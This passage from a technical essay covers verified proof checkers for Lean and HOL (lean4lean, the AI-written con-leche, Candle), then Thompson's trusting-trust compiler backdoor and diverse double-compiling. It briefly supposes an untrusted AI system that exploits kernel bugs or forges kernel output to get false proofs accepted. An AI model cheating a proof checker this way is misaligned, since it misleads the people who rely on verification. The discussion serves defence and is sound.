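3. By inversion, equal function types have equal inputs, so A equals C.
4. The argument therefore has type A, and the substitution is safe.

Carneiro's 2019 thesis included a proof of both properties, which he now says contains an error. Typing and equality depend on each other in Lean. For example, two proofs are equal whenever they prove the same proposition, so the kernel has to check their types to compare them. To avoid circularity, the thesis assigned levels to derivations and used induction on those levels. When a term with a derivation at level $i$ replaces a variable in a derivation at level $j$, the induction requires the result to be at level $\max(i, j)$, but the argument only guarantees level $i + j$. With levels 2 and 3, the result has to be at level 3 but is only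 guaranteed to be at level 5, so the induction fails.

Carneiro still believes the conjectures. The consistency of Lean does not depend on them, because the thesis also gave a way to build the set-theoretic model without unique typing. The correctness proof for lean4lean needs them in some form, as does other work. *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (Blanqui and Vaishnav, 2026) translates a simplified version of Lean into Dedukti, the system for rechecking proofs from different logics. It proves the translation sound only for parts of Lean in which every term has a unique type.

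The task was easier here for MetaRocq because its rules for equality do not mention types, which *Lean4Lean* describes as a massive simplification. A Rocq term can have several types because each universe includes the members of the lower ones, but each term has a most specific type that serves the same purpose as a unique type.

### Inductive types, the largest gap

The Lean4Lean program handles every kind of inductive type that Lean allows, but its theory does not yet define which computation rules a valid inductive declaration should add. Carneiro's typing rules allow extra equations, and it remains to be proved that inductive types add only harmless ones.

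The equations can be intricate even for a simple pair of types. If `Even` and `Odd` refer to each other, each needs a recursor that covers both types. Simplifying the recursor for `Even` on a proof that a number is even leads to the recursor for `Odd` on a proof that the number below it is odd, which leads back to `Even`. Nested types add the temporary copies that caused bug #14576.

De Moura wrote in August 2026 that lean4lean's proof still did not cover inductive types, and that trying to finish this part would have exposed the bug. That is plausible, since the proof would have required every argument to have the right type, and the kernel never checked one of them. But verification protects only the parts of a kernel it covers, and an AI-assisted attack found the bug before the proof reached inductive types. By August, Carneiro had been publishing on lean4lean for more than two years.

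#### Building complicated types from simple ones

A program can justify each inductive type declaration separately, as an alternative to proving that the kernel's code for inductive types is right in every case. The tool that Breitner kept from his experiment with set theory is based on this idea and constructs Lean's inductive types from five basic ones.

The tree type from earlier, in which a tree consists of a list of smaller trees, shows how such a translation can begin. A single type with a true-or-false label can do the work of both trees and lists of trees:

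```
inductive T : Bool → Type where
  | node : T false → T true
  | nil  : T false
  | cons : T true → T false → T false
```

`T true` is the type of trees and `T false` is the type of lists of trees. The nesting has gone, and only one type refers to itself. To recover the original declaration, the translation has to:

1. define `Tree` as `T true`;
2. define functions that convert between `T false` and the ordinary type `List Tree`, and prove that they undo each other;
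3. define the constructor, with its declared type `List Tree → Tree`, by converting the list first;
4. define a recursor with the declared type, and prove that it satisfies the declared equations.

Breitner's tool goes further than Lean 3's old translation and reduces even the single remaining type to its basic ones.

The kernel can check all these definitions and proofs as usual, so nobody has to trust the translator that wrote them. A bug in the translator produces a construction that fails the check. For a dangerous declaration such as `Bad`, no correct construction exists unless Lean is already inconsistent. The approach should also catch the trick behind bug #14576, because the constructor's declared type includes the nonsensical expression that Lean's kernel skipped, and the checker would have to examine that type before accepting the definition.

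The constructed recursor is less convenient for everyday use because its equations may be theorems that a user has to invoke, whereas the kernel applies the built-in recursor's equations automatically. This doesn't affect a soundness argument, because both kinds of equality mean the same thing in the set-theoretic model. The construction can therefore justify the kernel's built-in rules without replacing them.

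Lean Kernel Arena has an entry called ind-models, which, judging by its name, is probably a checker based on this work. In November 2026 it passed all 247 tests that have an expected result. It took 36 minutes to check Mathlib, 7% longer than the official kernel. If the entry does check a construction for every inductive type, the extra assurance adds little checking time, far less than Breitner's attempt to justify every computation step.

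### Con-leche: a soundness proof for a complete checker

*Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (POPL, 2026), a conference talk abstract, states that as of January 2026 nobody had formalised the proof that Lean's logic is sound in set theory. By October, a checker called con-leche had a machine-checked proof of this kind. Claude wrote the checker and its proof in Lean, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner.

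The theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, along the lines of Carneiro's 2019 model. Since `False` is the empty set in that model, con-leche never accepts a proof of it, provided that the set theory is consistent. (Taken literally, the theorem also means that con-leche cannot accept arbitrary axioms, because an environment with `False` as an axiom has no model.)

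MetaRocq's theorem compares a checker with a set of typing rules, which the reader must then trust. Con-leche's theorem is instead about truth in a model, so con-leche could safely accept something that Lean's official rules do not allow, as long as the result held in the model. Such a proof can in principle avoid unique typing, as Carneiro's consistency argument did.

It also has to cover inductive types. Mathlib is full of them, con-leche accepts Mathlib, and the theorem applies to everything con-leche accepts.

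Bresolin and Mamino note that the set theory is consistent exactly when Lean's logic is, so anyone who already trusts Lean's logic needs little further trust to accept the assumption that the set theory is consistent.

#### Who checked the proof of the checker?

An AI system wrote con-leche's proof and Lean's official kernel checked it, so Harrison's argument that nobody would exploit a kernel bug by accident offers little reassurance here. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked, though he might not notice a subtle case.

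Rechecking the proof is better evidence. The arena's tests include a 669 MB file named con-leche, presumably the export of the program and its proof. The official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and kiota all accept it, as does con-leche itself, in about a minute and a half. Kiota and nanoda are not ports of the official kernel, so several rather different programs would have to wrongly accept a fake proof.

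People also have to read the theorem's statement, including the definitions of "accepts" and "model". A mistake there could result in a theorem that appears to guarantee soundness but guarantees much less.

#### Speed, coverage and use

Although con-leche is verified, in November it checked Mathlib in 17 minutes of computing time, half the official kernel's time. The fastest unverified checker took about one minute, so users who choose con-leche over it still give up speed for verification.

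Users also want a checker to accept valid proofs, and con-leche has no completeness theorem comparable to MetaRocq's. In the arena it gave no wrong answers but declined nine tests. Two of these involve unsafe or partial definitions, which could lead to a proof of `False` if accepted, and two use unusual numbering in the export file. Another is cedar, a real 863 MB development that the official kernel checks in two and a half minutes, so people working on cedar don't yet benefit from con-leche's theorem.

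Con-leche has nonetheless reached users in a way that MetaRocq's checker has not. It ships with Lean 4.35 as one of the kernels that supplement the official kernel in "paranoid" mode. Breitner reports that when Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the people who rushed to check it used con-leche.

The theorem is about con-leche's Lean source code, but the program that runs is produced by Lean's compiler and relies on Lean's runtime. De Moura expects any remaining unsoundness to be in the compiler or runtime. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm, which is why the two programs decline the same nine tests.

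Both programs depend on compilers that nobody has proved correct, but a fault in Lean's compiler is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so running both protects a user well against compiler bugs. Running both adds almost no protection against a mistake in the theorem's statement, because con-ron inherits its guarantee from con-leche.

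## CakeML and Candle: a proof checker verified down to machine code

A compiler turns Lean or OCaml source code into machine code, which runs with the help of a runtime. A proof about source code, such as con-leche's, covers neither the compiler nor the runtime, and in 2026 people found two serious faults in Lean's runtime. In October, de Moura wrote that Lean's developers want to verify parts of their compiler.

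The HOL systems depend even more on the languages they are written in. Abrahamsson (2022), in *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic*, points out that the implementations of these languages are far more complex than the kernels that run on them. HOL Light also relies on OCaml's type system to protect its theorems, but a hostile script could still forge one using `Obj.magic`, an OCaml function that lets a program treat a value of any type as a value of any other.

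One way to avoid trusting a compiler is to prove properties of the machine code it produced. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) did this for the library behind the Signal messaging protocol. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model. This works for a program whose machine code is fixed. But HOL Light users write new tactics as they go, and only a proof about the compiler itself can cover code not yet written.

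### A compiler inside the logic

CakeML is a programming language in the same family as OCaml. Its developers proved its compiler correct in HOL4, a proof assistant closely related to HOL Light. Ramana Kumar, Magnus Myreen, Michael Norrish and Scott Owens introduced it in 2014. The method begins with writing the compiler as a mathematical function, and a toy version in Lean's notation shows why this helps:

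```
inductive Exp where
  | num : Nat → Exp
  | add : Exp → Exp → Exp

inductive Instr where
  | push : Nat → Instr
  | add  : Instr

def compile : Exp → List Instr
  | .num n   => [.push n]
  | .add a b => compile a ++ compile b ++ [.add]
```

The source language has only numbers and addition. The target machine has a stack: `push` puts a number on top, and `add` replaces the top two numbers with their sum. The compiler is correct if, for every expression $e$ and every stack $s$,

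$$\text{run}(\text{compile}(e),\ s) = \text{value}(e) :: s.$$

Running the compiled code leaves the value of $e$ on top of the original stack. The proof is a short induction on $e$.

Now suppose someone wants machine code for 1 + 2. They could run the compiler as an ordinary program and copy down its output, but then they would have to trust whatever ran it. A proof assistant can instead unfold the definition of `compile` using its own rules of inference, which gives a theorem:

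$$\text{compile}(1+2) = [\text{push } 1,\ \text{push } 2,\ \text{add}].$$

Together with the correctness theorem, this implies

$$\text{run}([\text{push } 1,\ \text{push } 2,\ \text{add}],\ s) = 3 :: s.$$

The last theorem is about three particular instructions and doesn't mention the compiler at all.

### The bootstrap, step by step

CakeML's developers do the same thing with a much larger program, the CakeML compiler. They can't apply the compiler to itself directly, because it is a function in HOL4's logic and only accepts programs written in CakeML.

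1. They define `compile` as a function in HOL4's logic. It takes the syntax tree of a CakeML program and returns machine code.
2. They prove that, for every program, the machine code behaves as the source program does.
3. A tool translates the HOL function `compile` into CakeML source code. Each time the tool runs, it also proves that the code it has just written computes the same results as the original function. If the tool has a bug, this proof fails.
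4. HOL4 evaluates `compile` on that source code by inference. The result is a theorem of the form `compile(source) = machine code`.
5. The theorems from steps 2, 3 and 4 combine into one about the machine code alone: when it runs, it computes the function `compile`.

Most compilers that compile themselves do so with an earlier compiled version and can inherit its faults, including faults planted on purpose, as Ken Thompson demonstrated in 1984. Step 4 needs no earlier version of the CakeML compiler, because HOL4 derives the machine code. This derivation is slow, since HOL4 has to justify every step of a long computation.

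The translation tool originally handled only pure functions, which return a result and do nothing else. Abrahamsson and his co-authors extended it to functions that change stored data, raise exceptions, or read and write files, all of which a proof assistant does.

### What the compiler theorem assumes

Let $P$ be a CakeML program and $M$ the machine code that the compiler produces from it. If $P$ never gets stuck on a type error and the machine starts in a suitable state, then

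$$\text{behaviours}(M) \subseteq \text{behaviours}(P) \cup \{\text{behaviours of } P \text{ cut short by a resource limit}\}.$$

A behaviour here is the sequence of a program's inputs and outputs, together with whether it stops. So the machine code can't do anything that the source program couldn't, except give up early. The phrase "suitable state" covers several assumptions:

- Memory. The machine code is in memory, the processor is about to execute its first instruction, and the program has space of its own for data. The theorem doesn't guarantee that there is *enough* space. For a proof checker this is harmless, because stopping early means printing fewer theorems, not false ones.
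- Foreign calls. A CakeML program can't open a file by itself, so it calls a small amount of C code. The theorem describes what these calls should do, using a model of the command line and the file system. It assumes that the C code matches the model and leaves the rest of the program's memory alone.
- The processor. The proof uses a formal model of the processor's instructions, and a real chip has to behave like the model.

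There has been some progress on the first and last of these. A 2020 CakeML paper is about proving how much memory a program needs, and a 2019 one is about running compiled CakeML programs on a verified processor. That processor was a proof of concept, and people who use ordinary computers still have to trust the chip.

### Candle's logic and kernel

Candle is a clone of HOL Light that runs on CakeML. Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2022) proved it sound down to its machine code, starting from a kernel that Kumar and colleagues had already verified in HOL4.

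Proving that a kernel accepts only true statements requires a definition of "true". Kumar and colleagues, like Harrison, interpreted types as sets and terms as members of those sets. Harrison's model had a fixed list of types and constants, whereas theirs allows for a context, which lists the types, constants, definitions and axioms introduced so far. A statement is valid in a context if it is true under every interpretation that satisfies everything in the context.

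They then proved that each inference rule derives only valid statements from valid statements. For example, one rule derives $s = u$ from $s = t$ and $t = u$. If $s$ and $t$ stand for the same member of a set, and so do $t$ and $u$, then $s$ and $u$ do too. Further proofs connect the rules to the kernel's functions, and those functions to the CakeML code that the translation tool generates.

HOL4's logic is essentially the same as Candle's, so by Gödel's second theorem HOL4 can't prove that logic consistent. Harrison got around this by adding an axiom about a large set. Kumar and colleagues avoided a new axiom by proving a conditional theorem instead. They showed that if there is a collection of objects that obeys the usual principles for forming sets and includes an infinite set, then everything the rules derive is valid. This condition requires only ordinary set theory, whereas the models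 of Lean's logic also need inaccessible cardinals.

Arve Gengelbach and Johannes Åman Pohjola later extended the verified kernel to allow overloading, where one constant has different definitions for different types, as in Isabelle. Overloading needs a check for circular definitions, and Isabelle's check had once let through a contradiction. According to Abrahamsson, a verified check existed by 2022, though Candle did not yet use it.

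### Protecting theorems from users' code

A sound kernel isn't enough if user code can create a theorem without calling the kernel. HOL Light relies on OCaml's type system to prevent this. CakeML also has a type system, which has been proved sound, but the formal definition of how CakeML programs run contains almost no type information, so the proof about Candle could not simply rely on types.

Candle's developers added two restrictions on user code, which Candle enforces by inspecting the code before running it. User code can't call the constructors for types, terms and theorems, and it can't write to an output channel reserved for the kernel. It can still take a theorem apart to look at its contents, and it can call any of the kernel's functions.

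They then had to prove that the restrictions are sufficient. A value is *safe* if every type and term inside it is well formed and every theorem inside it has a derivation in the current context. The proof shows that if all values are safe at the start, they stay safe whatever the user runs. Most program steps are easy to handle because putting a theorem into a list or passing it to a function doesn't change it. New theorems appear only when the program calls a kernel function, and the earlier proofs about the kernel cover that case.

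There was a snag. The proof about the kernel function `ASSUME`, which takes a term A and returns the theorem A ⊢ A, holds only if its input really is a term. With no type information, nothing in the proof excluded a call with, say, a number. The developers' solution was to add a line that does nothing:

```
fun ASSUME tm = ((case tm of Var _ _ => () | _ => ()); ...);
```

The `case` expression checks whether `tm` is a variable and returns the same empty result either way. But in CakeML's formal definition, a program that performs this check on a number gets stuck on a type error, and a separate proof shows that Candle never gets stuck. So `tm` must be a term. The compiler deletes the expression because it has no effect, so the check doesn't slow Candle down.

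The start of the program needed a separate argument because CakeML's basic library runs before the kernel's types exist. CakeML gives each new datatype the next unused number. Nothing the library creates can carry a number assigned later, so the library can't have made a fake theorem in advance.

### An interactive loop that runs the compiler

HOL Light users type a command, look at the result, and decide what to try next. To support this, Candle contains the CakeML compiler and uses it on every command:

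1. Candle reads the command and parses it. The parser accepts HOL Light's version of OCaml syntax.
2. The type checker examines the command. If it finds no error, Candle adds code to print the result and fetch the next command.
3. The compiler turns all this into machine code, places it in the running program's own memory, and jumps to it.
4. If the code finishes normally, Candle keeps the new definitions. If it fails, Candle reports the error and goes back to the old ones.

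The third step relies on `Eval`, which the developers had only recently added to CakeML. CakeML's type system can't guarantee that `Eval` is safe, so users can't call it in their own code, and the developers proved by hand that the loop never gets stuck.

Candle's developers did not have to prove that the read-eval-print loop does what its users want. If the parser misreads a command, the user may get a different theorem from the one they intended, but it will still be a theorem. This saved a great deal of work and lets users replace the code that reads commands and displays results.

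### The end-to-end theorem

The compiler theorem is about a program's input and output, so the final theorem about Candle must be too. It can't cover everything that appears on the screen, because any user can make Candle print the text `|- F`, which looks like a proof of a falsehood, and can also replace the code that normally displays theorems.

This is why the kernel has its own output channel. A kernel function called `print_thm` writes a theorem to it in a format that is ugly but unambiguous. For the theorem that T (truth) holds, the output contains this line:

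```
(Sequent nil (Const T (Tyapp bool)))
```

Here `nil` means that the theorem has no assumptions. The function then prints the context, including the definition of T. A reader or a program can recover from this text exactly which theorem the kernel produced, so tricks like naming a constant "1 = 0" don't work. A Candle user can add a false axiom and derive nonsense from it, but the axiom will appear in the printed context.

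By the end-to-end theorem, if the machine starts in a suitable state, then whatever the user types, every message on the kernel's channel consists of a context and a statement that the rules of higher-order logic derive in that context. The set-theoretic condition is needed only for the further step of showing that derivable statements are valid.

*Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar, 2025) is a longer journal version of the 2022 paper and presents the same guarantee. Milawa had a proof that reaches machine code before Candle did, but Milawa's logic is much simpler.

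To benefit fully from the theorem, a user has to edit a function in a C file and rebuild the program to separate `print_thm`'s messages from other output. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, `print_thm` writes by default to the same place as all other output. A hostile script could therefore print a fake message in the kernel's format, and nobody could tell it from a real one. This change hardly matters for someone working on their own proofs, but anyone who uses Candle to judge proofs from an untrusted AI system should make it.

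### Effort, speed and use

Candle builds on ten years of earlier work on CakeML. The project's publication list begins with a 2012 paper on the translation tool and had reached 58 entries by 2026. The compiler proof took a lot of work, but any number of programs can use it, and many of the papers have nothing to do with theorem proving. Once the compiler theorem and the proofs about Candle's source code were in place, carrying soundness down to the machine code took only a few lines.

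To move HOL Light's library to Candle, the developers had to alter or leave out some of its files, because CakeML lacks some features of OCaml, such as record types and a function that can compare values of any type. They also wrote replacements for two OCaml libraries, which were 250 and 285 lines long. By 2022 Candle could run most of the files that HOL Light loads when it starts, as well as many of the proofs in HOL Light's library and its collection of 100 well-known theorems.

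HOL Light normally runs as bytecode, which OCaml interprets one instruction at a time, while Candle compiles each command to machine code. Candle should therefore be faster on long computations and slightly slower on short commands, where compiling may take longer than running. Doing calculations by inference slows any HOL system more than interpreting or compiling does. To prove that 123 × 456 = 56,088, for example, HOL Light works through the digits and justifies each step with the kernel's primitive rules.

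Abrahamsson and Myreen (2023) therefore gave Candle's kernel a function that does the calculation directly and returns the equation as a theorem. It can also run recursive functions if the user supplies the equations that define them. For certain proofs by calculation, this was several orders of magnitude faster.

Abrahamsson and Myreen extended Candle's soundness proof to cover the new function, so users get the speed without having to trust the extra code. Without such a proof, adding fast evaluation to a kernel would normally be worrying, given Rocq's record of bugs in this area. Probably the best practical argument for verifying a kernel is that its developers no longer have to choose between keeping it small and making it fast.

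In *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs*, Abrahamsson and Myreen later copied the function back into HOL4 with minor changes and tested it on the back end of the CakeML compiler. Evaluating that code inside the logic became about ten times faster, which speeds up the slowest part of the bootstrap. HOL4's version doesn't have the full guarantee, because the proof is about Candle's kernel, not HOL4's.

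Abrahamsson also built a separate program on the verified kernel to check recorded proofs in the OpenTheory format. It has no interactive loop, and its soundness proof also covers the machine code. Other researchers have used CakeML to build simpler checkers. A solver that decides whether a huge logical formula has a solution can output a certificate for its answer, which a small verified program can then check. CakeML checkers also exist for vote counts and bounds on rounding errors, and since 2025 for results about a simple kind of neural network.

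Candle also has a commercial user, the company that Kumar was launching when he published his Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. He therefore had an interest in making Lean look bad, but his example was fair. De Moura described the bug behind it as an implementation mistake, not a hole in Lean's theory, and Candle's theorem rules out such mistakes in Candle's own kernel. This is little help to Lean's users, who can't simply hand their proofs to Candle because its logic is much weaker than Lean's.

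### What a user of Candle still has to trust

Candle moves several items from the trusted column to the proved one:

| Component | HOL Light | con-leche | Candle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel code | Trusted, though Harrison verified a model of it | Proved | Proved |
| Protection from users' code | Trusted (OCaml's type system) | Not needed, since it reads only an export file | Proved |
| Compiler | Trusted | Trusted | Proved |
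| Memory management and large numbers | Trusted | Trusted | Proved |
| C code for input and output | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| Operating system and hardware | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| Program that checked the soundness proof | None | Lean's kernel and several other checkers | HOL4 |

The C code is short, but an ordinary C compiler builds it and an ordinary linker joins it to the verified machine code. Linux then has to load the result correctly and keep other programs from changing its memory. If any of these goes wrong, the machine either doesn't start in the state the theorem assumes or doesn't stay in a state the model describes, so the theorem no longer applies.

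The processor model could also contain a mistake, because modern instruction sets are enormous and someone has to write the model from the manufacturer's description. A mistake that affects Candle is unlikely, since the compiler needs only some of the instructions and the model can be tested against real chips. A flaw in the physical chip is a separate risk that a model of its instructions would not reveal.

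Someone also has to read the end-to-end theorem, which means reading the rules of higher-order logic, the format of the printed theorems, the definition of a suitable starting state and the processor model. They don't have to read the definition of the CakeML language or the compiler, which appear in the proof but not in its final statement. A mistake in either could make the proof fail but couldn't make Candle unsound.

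HOL4, the last item in the table, checked the proofs about CakeML and Candle. It is an LCF-style system, and nobody has verified its kernel down to machine code, so a soundness bug there could in principle have let through a false lemma about CakeML. Harrison's argument about accidents applies well here, because people with no wish to cheat wrote most of these proofs over many years, before AI systems could search for kernel bugs.

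HOL4 in turn runs on Poly/ML, an unverified implementation of ML with a runtime written in C++. Someone who distrusts HOL4 can read its source code, but Poly/ML compiled that source into the machine code that checked the proofs, and other compilers produced Poly/ML's own machine code.

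## Compilers that hide changes in their own output

Reading HOL4's source shows how HOL4 behaves only if Poly/ML compiled that source faithfully. A tampered-with compiler could add code that appears nowhere in a program's source. Reading the compiler's own source might not reveal the tampering either. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), which builds up the attack in three stages.

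### Thompson's three stages

The first stage is a program that prints its own text. This sounds impossible, because the program would have to contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on. The solution is to use one piece of text twice, as an instruction and as data. Here is a version in English:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

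A program can be written to print its own source code. Thompson pointed out that such a program can also contain any amount of extra material and reproduce it.

The second stage concerns the C compiler, which is itself a C program. C programmers write `\n` for a new line, and the compiler has to turn this into the number 10. Its source does this with a line that amounts to "if the next character is n, return `\n`". The number 10 comes from the compiler's existing binary, the machine code that runs, which puts it into the next binary even though it appears nowhere in the source.

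To add `\v`, for a vertical tab, Thompson first had to write its character code, 11, in the compiler's source. Once he had compiled and installed that version, he could replace the 11 with `\v`. The number was then gone from the source, but every later compiler binary still contained it.

In the third stage, Thompson did the same with a malicious change. He altered the compiler to recognise the source of the Unix login program and make it accept an extra password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change, which used the self-reproducing program to insert both changes whenever the compiler compiled its own source. He compiled the altered source once, installed the result, and deleted both changes from the source. From then on, the installed compiler put the back door into the login program and both changes into each new copy of the compiler,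 even though the source of both programs was clean.

Thompson actually built such a compiler. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports that nobody released it to the outside world, and that a bug made it one byte longer each time it compiled itself. Its users noticed the extra bytes and tinkered with the compiler until the hidden code stopped reproducing itself, perhaps without realising what they had found. Criminals have since used a simpler method. In 2015, XcodeGhost, a tampered copy of Apple's development tools, put malicious code into more than 4,000 apps by one estimate.

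### A clean kernel with a hidden exception

A kernel for Lean or Rocq has a function that decides whether two types are equal. A corrupted compiler could recognise this function and make it return true whenever a certain obscure name appears. Anyone who knew the name could then prove `False`. Ordinary proofs would check as usual, and the kernel would pass every public test.

Reading the kernel's source would not reveal the exception, and neither would a proof about that source, such as con-leche's. Rerunning the proof on another computer doesn't help if both computers run the same binary.

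The attack is hard to carry out, though. The hidden change has to detect the kernel's source, which developers keep editing, and it would probably miss a checker written after the change was planted. The soundness bugs of 2026 were much easier to exploit, but they were in the source, where developers could find and fix them.

### Diverse double-compiling

In a very short online posting in 1998, Henry Spencer suggested a way to detect Thompson's attack. Wheeler (2009) developed the suggestion into a detailed method in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*.

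Suppose a compiler's developers publish its source $s$ and a binary $A$. They say that they compiled $s$ with an older compiler, and then used the result, $P$, to compile $s$ again. A sceptic repeats the process, starting from an unrelated compiler $T$:

```
              first compilation            second compilation
developers:   s --(old compiler)--> P      s --(P)---> A
sceptic:      s --(T)-------------> P'     s --(P')--> A'
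```

P and P' will normally differ, because different compilers generate different machine code. T could even produce code for another type of processor. But P and P' are translations of the same source, so they should behave in the same way, and when they compile $s$ they should produce the same output. The sceptic therefore compares A with A', which must match bit for bit. If $c(s, X)$ is the binary that compiler $X$ produces from $s$, the test is

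$$A = c(s,\ c(s, T)).$$

If A contains Thompson's hidden changes, the test fails. T made P' from the clean source, so P' doesn't have the changes and doesn't put them into A'. To pass, the attacker would have had to plant changes in T that have exactly the same effect. (If the developers built A with a compiler that has different source, the sceptic uses that source in the first step.)

Wheeler recommends doing a simpler check first, compiling $s$ with A to see whether the output is A again. This lets the sceptic find out whether the build settings are right, but it can't detect the attack, because a corrupted compiler also reproduces itself.

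A match shows that A corresponds to $s$. It doesn't show that $s$ is correct or harmless, so someone still has to read it, but reading source is far easier than reading machine code. The method assumes that:

- T, the computer and the comparison program have no hidden changes that affect these two compilations. T can be slow, or even malicious towards other programs.
- T interprets $s$ as its authors intended, including any non-standard features of the language.
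- The compiler is deterministic, which means that it always produces the same output from the same input.

Wheeler derived the method's guarantee from explicit assumptions with an automated theorem prover, and had a separate program recheck the proof.

He also argued that Knight and Leveson's finding about shared failures matters little here, because nobody writes a self-reproducing back door by accident, so two compilers would not share one by chance.

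#### What happened when Wheeler tried it

Wheeler first tested tcc, a small C compiler, with GCC as the trusted compiler. The outputs didn't match, and after much effort he found two innocent causes. One was a bug that made tcc choose an unnecessarily long form of some instructions when it had compiled itself. The other was that tcc stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes and never set the last two. Once he had worked around both, the files were identical.

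His second test used a pair of Lisp compilers by Wolfgang Goerigk, one correct and one deliberately corrupted. Both compiled a factorial program correctly, and both could reproduce themselves from the correct source. The method's output matched the correct compiler but differed from the corrupted one, exposing the corruption. The differences included the code that looked for a login program.

The last test was on GCC, with Intel's compiler as T. It failed at first because GCC's build procedure copied the old version of a support library in the second round when it should have recompiled it, so the finished compiler was a mixture of two compilers' output. With that corrected, every bit matched.

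The GCC test shows that the method works on a large compiler, but it didn't show that a compiler people were using was free of hidden changes. Wheeler wanted to test the GCC binary that came with Fedora Linux, but Fedora had not recorded enough about how it built that binary, so he built his own from an old version of GCC. He also left the assembler and linker out of the test.

### Reproducible builds

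Missing records like Fedora's are a common problem. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and instructions gets exactly the same file. Many builds are not, for trivial reasons such as a date stored in the output or a list of files in no fixed order. Debian, another Linux distribution, has been removing such differences from its packages for years.

Reproducible builds protect users against an attacker who breaks into one build machine, because other people's builds will no longer match the published file, but they don't help if everyone starts with the same corrupted compiler. The Linux distribution StageX publishes a package only after at least two maintainers have built it on different hardware and obtained the same file. Two maintainers with the same corrupted compiler would also get matching files, so this agreement alone cannot rule out hidden back doors in compilers,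 although StageX's *Understanding Full-Source Bootstrapping* argues that it does. StageX's protection against Thompson's attack comes instead from what its compilers are originally built from.

### Starting from a few hundred bytes

A bootstrappable build doesn't rely on a large binary that nobody can rebuild from source. It starts from a seed, a program so small that a person can check every byte. The usual seed is hex0, which reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the corresponding bytes. One line of its source is

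```
58 # POP_EAX
```

The program ignores everything after the # and writes the single byte 58. The source of hex0 is therefore its own binary written out as digits, with comments. This is why GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, counts the seed as source code.

The stage0 project uses hex0 to build a slightly more capable program, hex1, then a linker, an assembler, and a compiler for a small part of C. That compiler can build Mes, a larger C compiler. The chain continues from Mes to tcc, then to an old version of GCC, and eventually to a modern one. GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) announced that more than 22,000 packages could now be traced back to one 357-byte program. In *A C++ toolchain from 357 bytes, in Bazel* (August 2026), Zakaria used a language model to help extend such a chain to version 22 of Clang, the other major open-source C++ compiler. The resulting toolchain compiled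 two of Google's C++ libraries without changes to their code, and all 236 tests passed.

| Project | Seed | Reaches | Existing binaries it still runs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Guix (2023) | 357 bytes | GCC and most of a Linux distribution | A 25 MiB program that directs the build, and the Linux kernel |
| Zakaria | 357 bytes | Clang 22 | The host's bash shell and operating system |
| StageX | 181 bytes | GCC 13, Clang and Rust | The host's container software and operating system |

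The last column matters more than the seed sizes because a corrupted shell or operating system could alter any file during the build, and both are far too large for anyone to check by hand. Builder-hex0, a tiny operating system kernel built from hex0, can run the early steps without Linux. Linuxiac's *GNU Guix 1.5 Brings Plasma 6.5, GNOME 46, Rootless Mode, and More* reports that Guix has reduced its prebuilt code further.

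Guix 1.5 also added fully bootstrapped compilers for Zig and Mono, for which a trustworthy GCC had not been enough. Most proof assistants have the same problem.

### What compiles the kernels

| Program | Language | Usual compiler | Where that compiler comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | C++, with a few functions in Lean | Clang, and Lean's own compiler | An earlier C++ compiler, and C files stored with Lean's source |
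| con-leche, lean4lean | Lean | Lean's own compiler, then a C compiler | The same stored C files |
| Rocq, HOL Light | OCaml | OCaml | A compiled copy of OCaml stored with its source |
| Isabelle, HOL4 | Standard ML | Poly/ML | A compiled copy of Poly/ML stored with its source |
| nanoda, kiota | Rust | Rust | An earlier release of Rust |

#### Lean's stored stage

Lean's developers wrote most of its compiler in Lean, so building Lean requires an existing copy of Lean. They therefore keep a folder called stage0 (unrelated to the project above), which holds C code that an earlier version of the compiler generated. An ordinary C compiler turns this code into a working Lean, which compiles the current source. The newly compiled Lean can then compile the same source again. The developers occasionally replace the stored C files with newer ones.

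This raises Thompson's problem. Someone could plant a self-reproducing change in the stored C files, and it could survive every later update without appearing in any Lean source. Regenerating the files and comparing them wouldn't reveal it, for the same reason that a corrupted compiler passes Wheeler's preliminary check. The files are text, so a reader could in principle find the change, but they are enormous and machine-generated.

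Lean's official kernel is less exposed than the rest of the system because most of it is written in C++, which Lean's compiler doesn't compile. Lean's compiler does compile con-leche and lean4lean, so a user who runs con-leche for its soundness theorem depends more on the stored files than a user of the unverified official kernel does.

Diverse double-compiling would need a second compiler for Lean, and there doesn't seem to be one that can handle the whole system. But Lean's earliest compilers were C++ programs, so someone could start from one of those and rebuild each set of stored files in order. They would have to read the source of every version, because of what Wheeler calls a "pop-up" attack, in which malicious code appears in the source of one version and is removed from the next. The code remains in the compiled compiler, and a reader who checks only the source of the first and last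 versions would miss it.

#### OCaml and Standard ML

In the Camlboot project (2022), Nathanaëlle Courant, Julien Lepiller and Gabriel Scherer checked OCaml 4.07 for hidden changes of this kind. They wrote a separate, slow implementation of OCaml and used it as the trusted compiler, and the result matched the stored copy bit for bit. This is good news for Rocq and HOL Light, but their users now run newer versions of OCaml, and someone would have to follow the chain of compilers forward from 4.07 to cover them.

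There seems to be no comparable result for Poly/ML. HOL4 has also run on Moscow ML, a different implementation of Standard ML, so its users can recheck a proof without Poly/ML.

#### Checkers from unrelated toolchains

Lean's users can run checkers built with different compilers and compare the results, which is an easier defence than double-compiling because the binaries don't have to match. To get a false theorem past both the official kernel and nanoda through compromised compilers, an attacker would need a hidden change that works in each checker.

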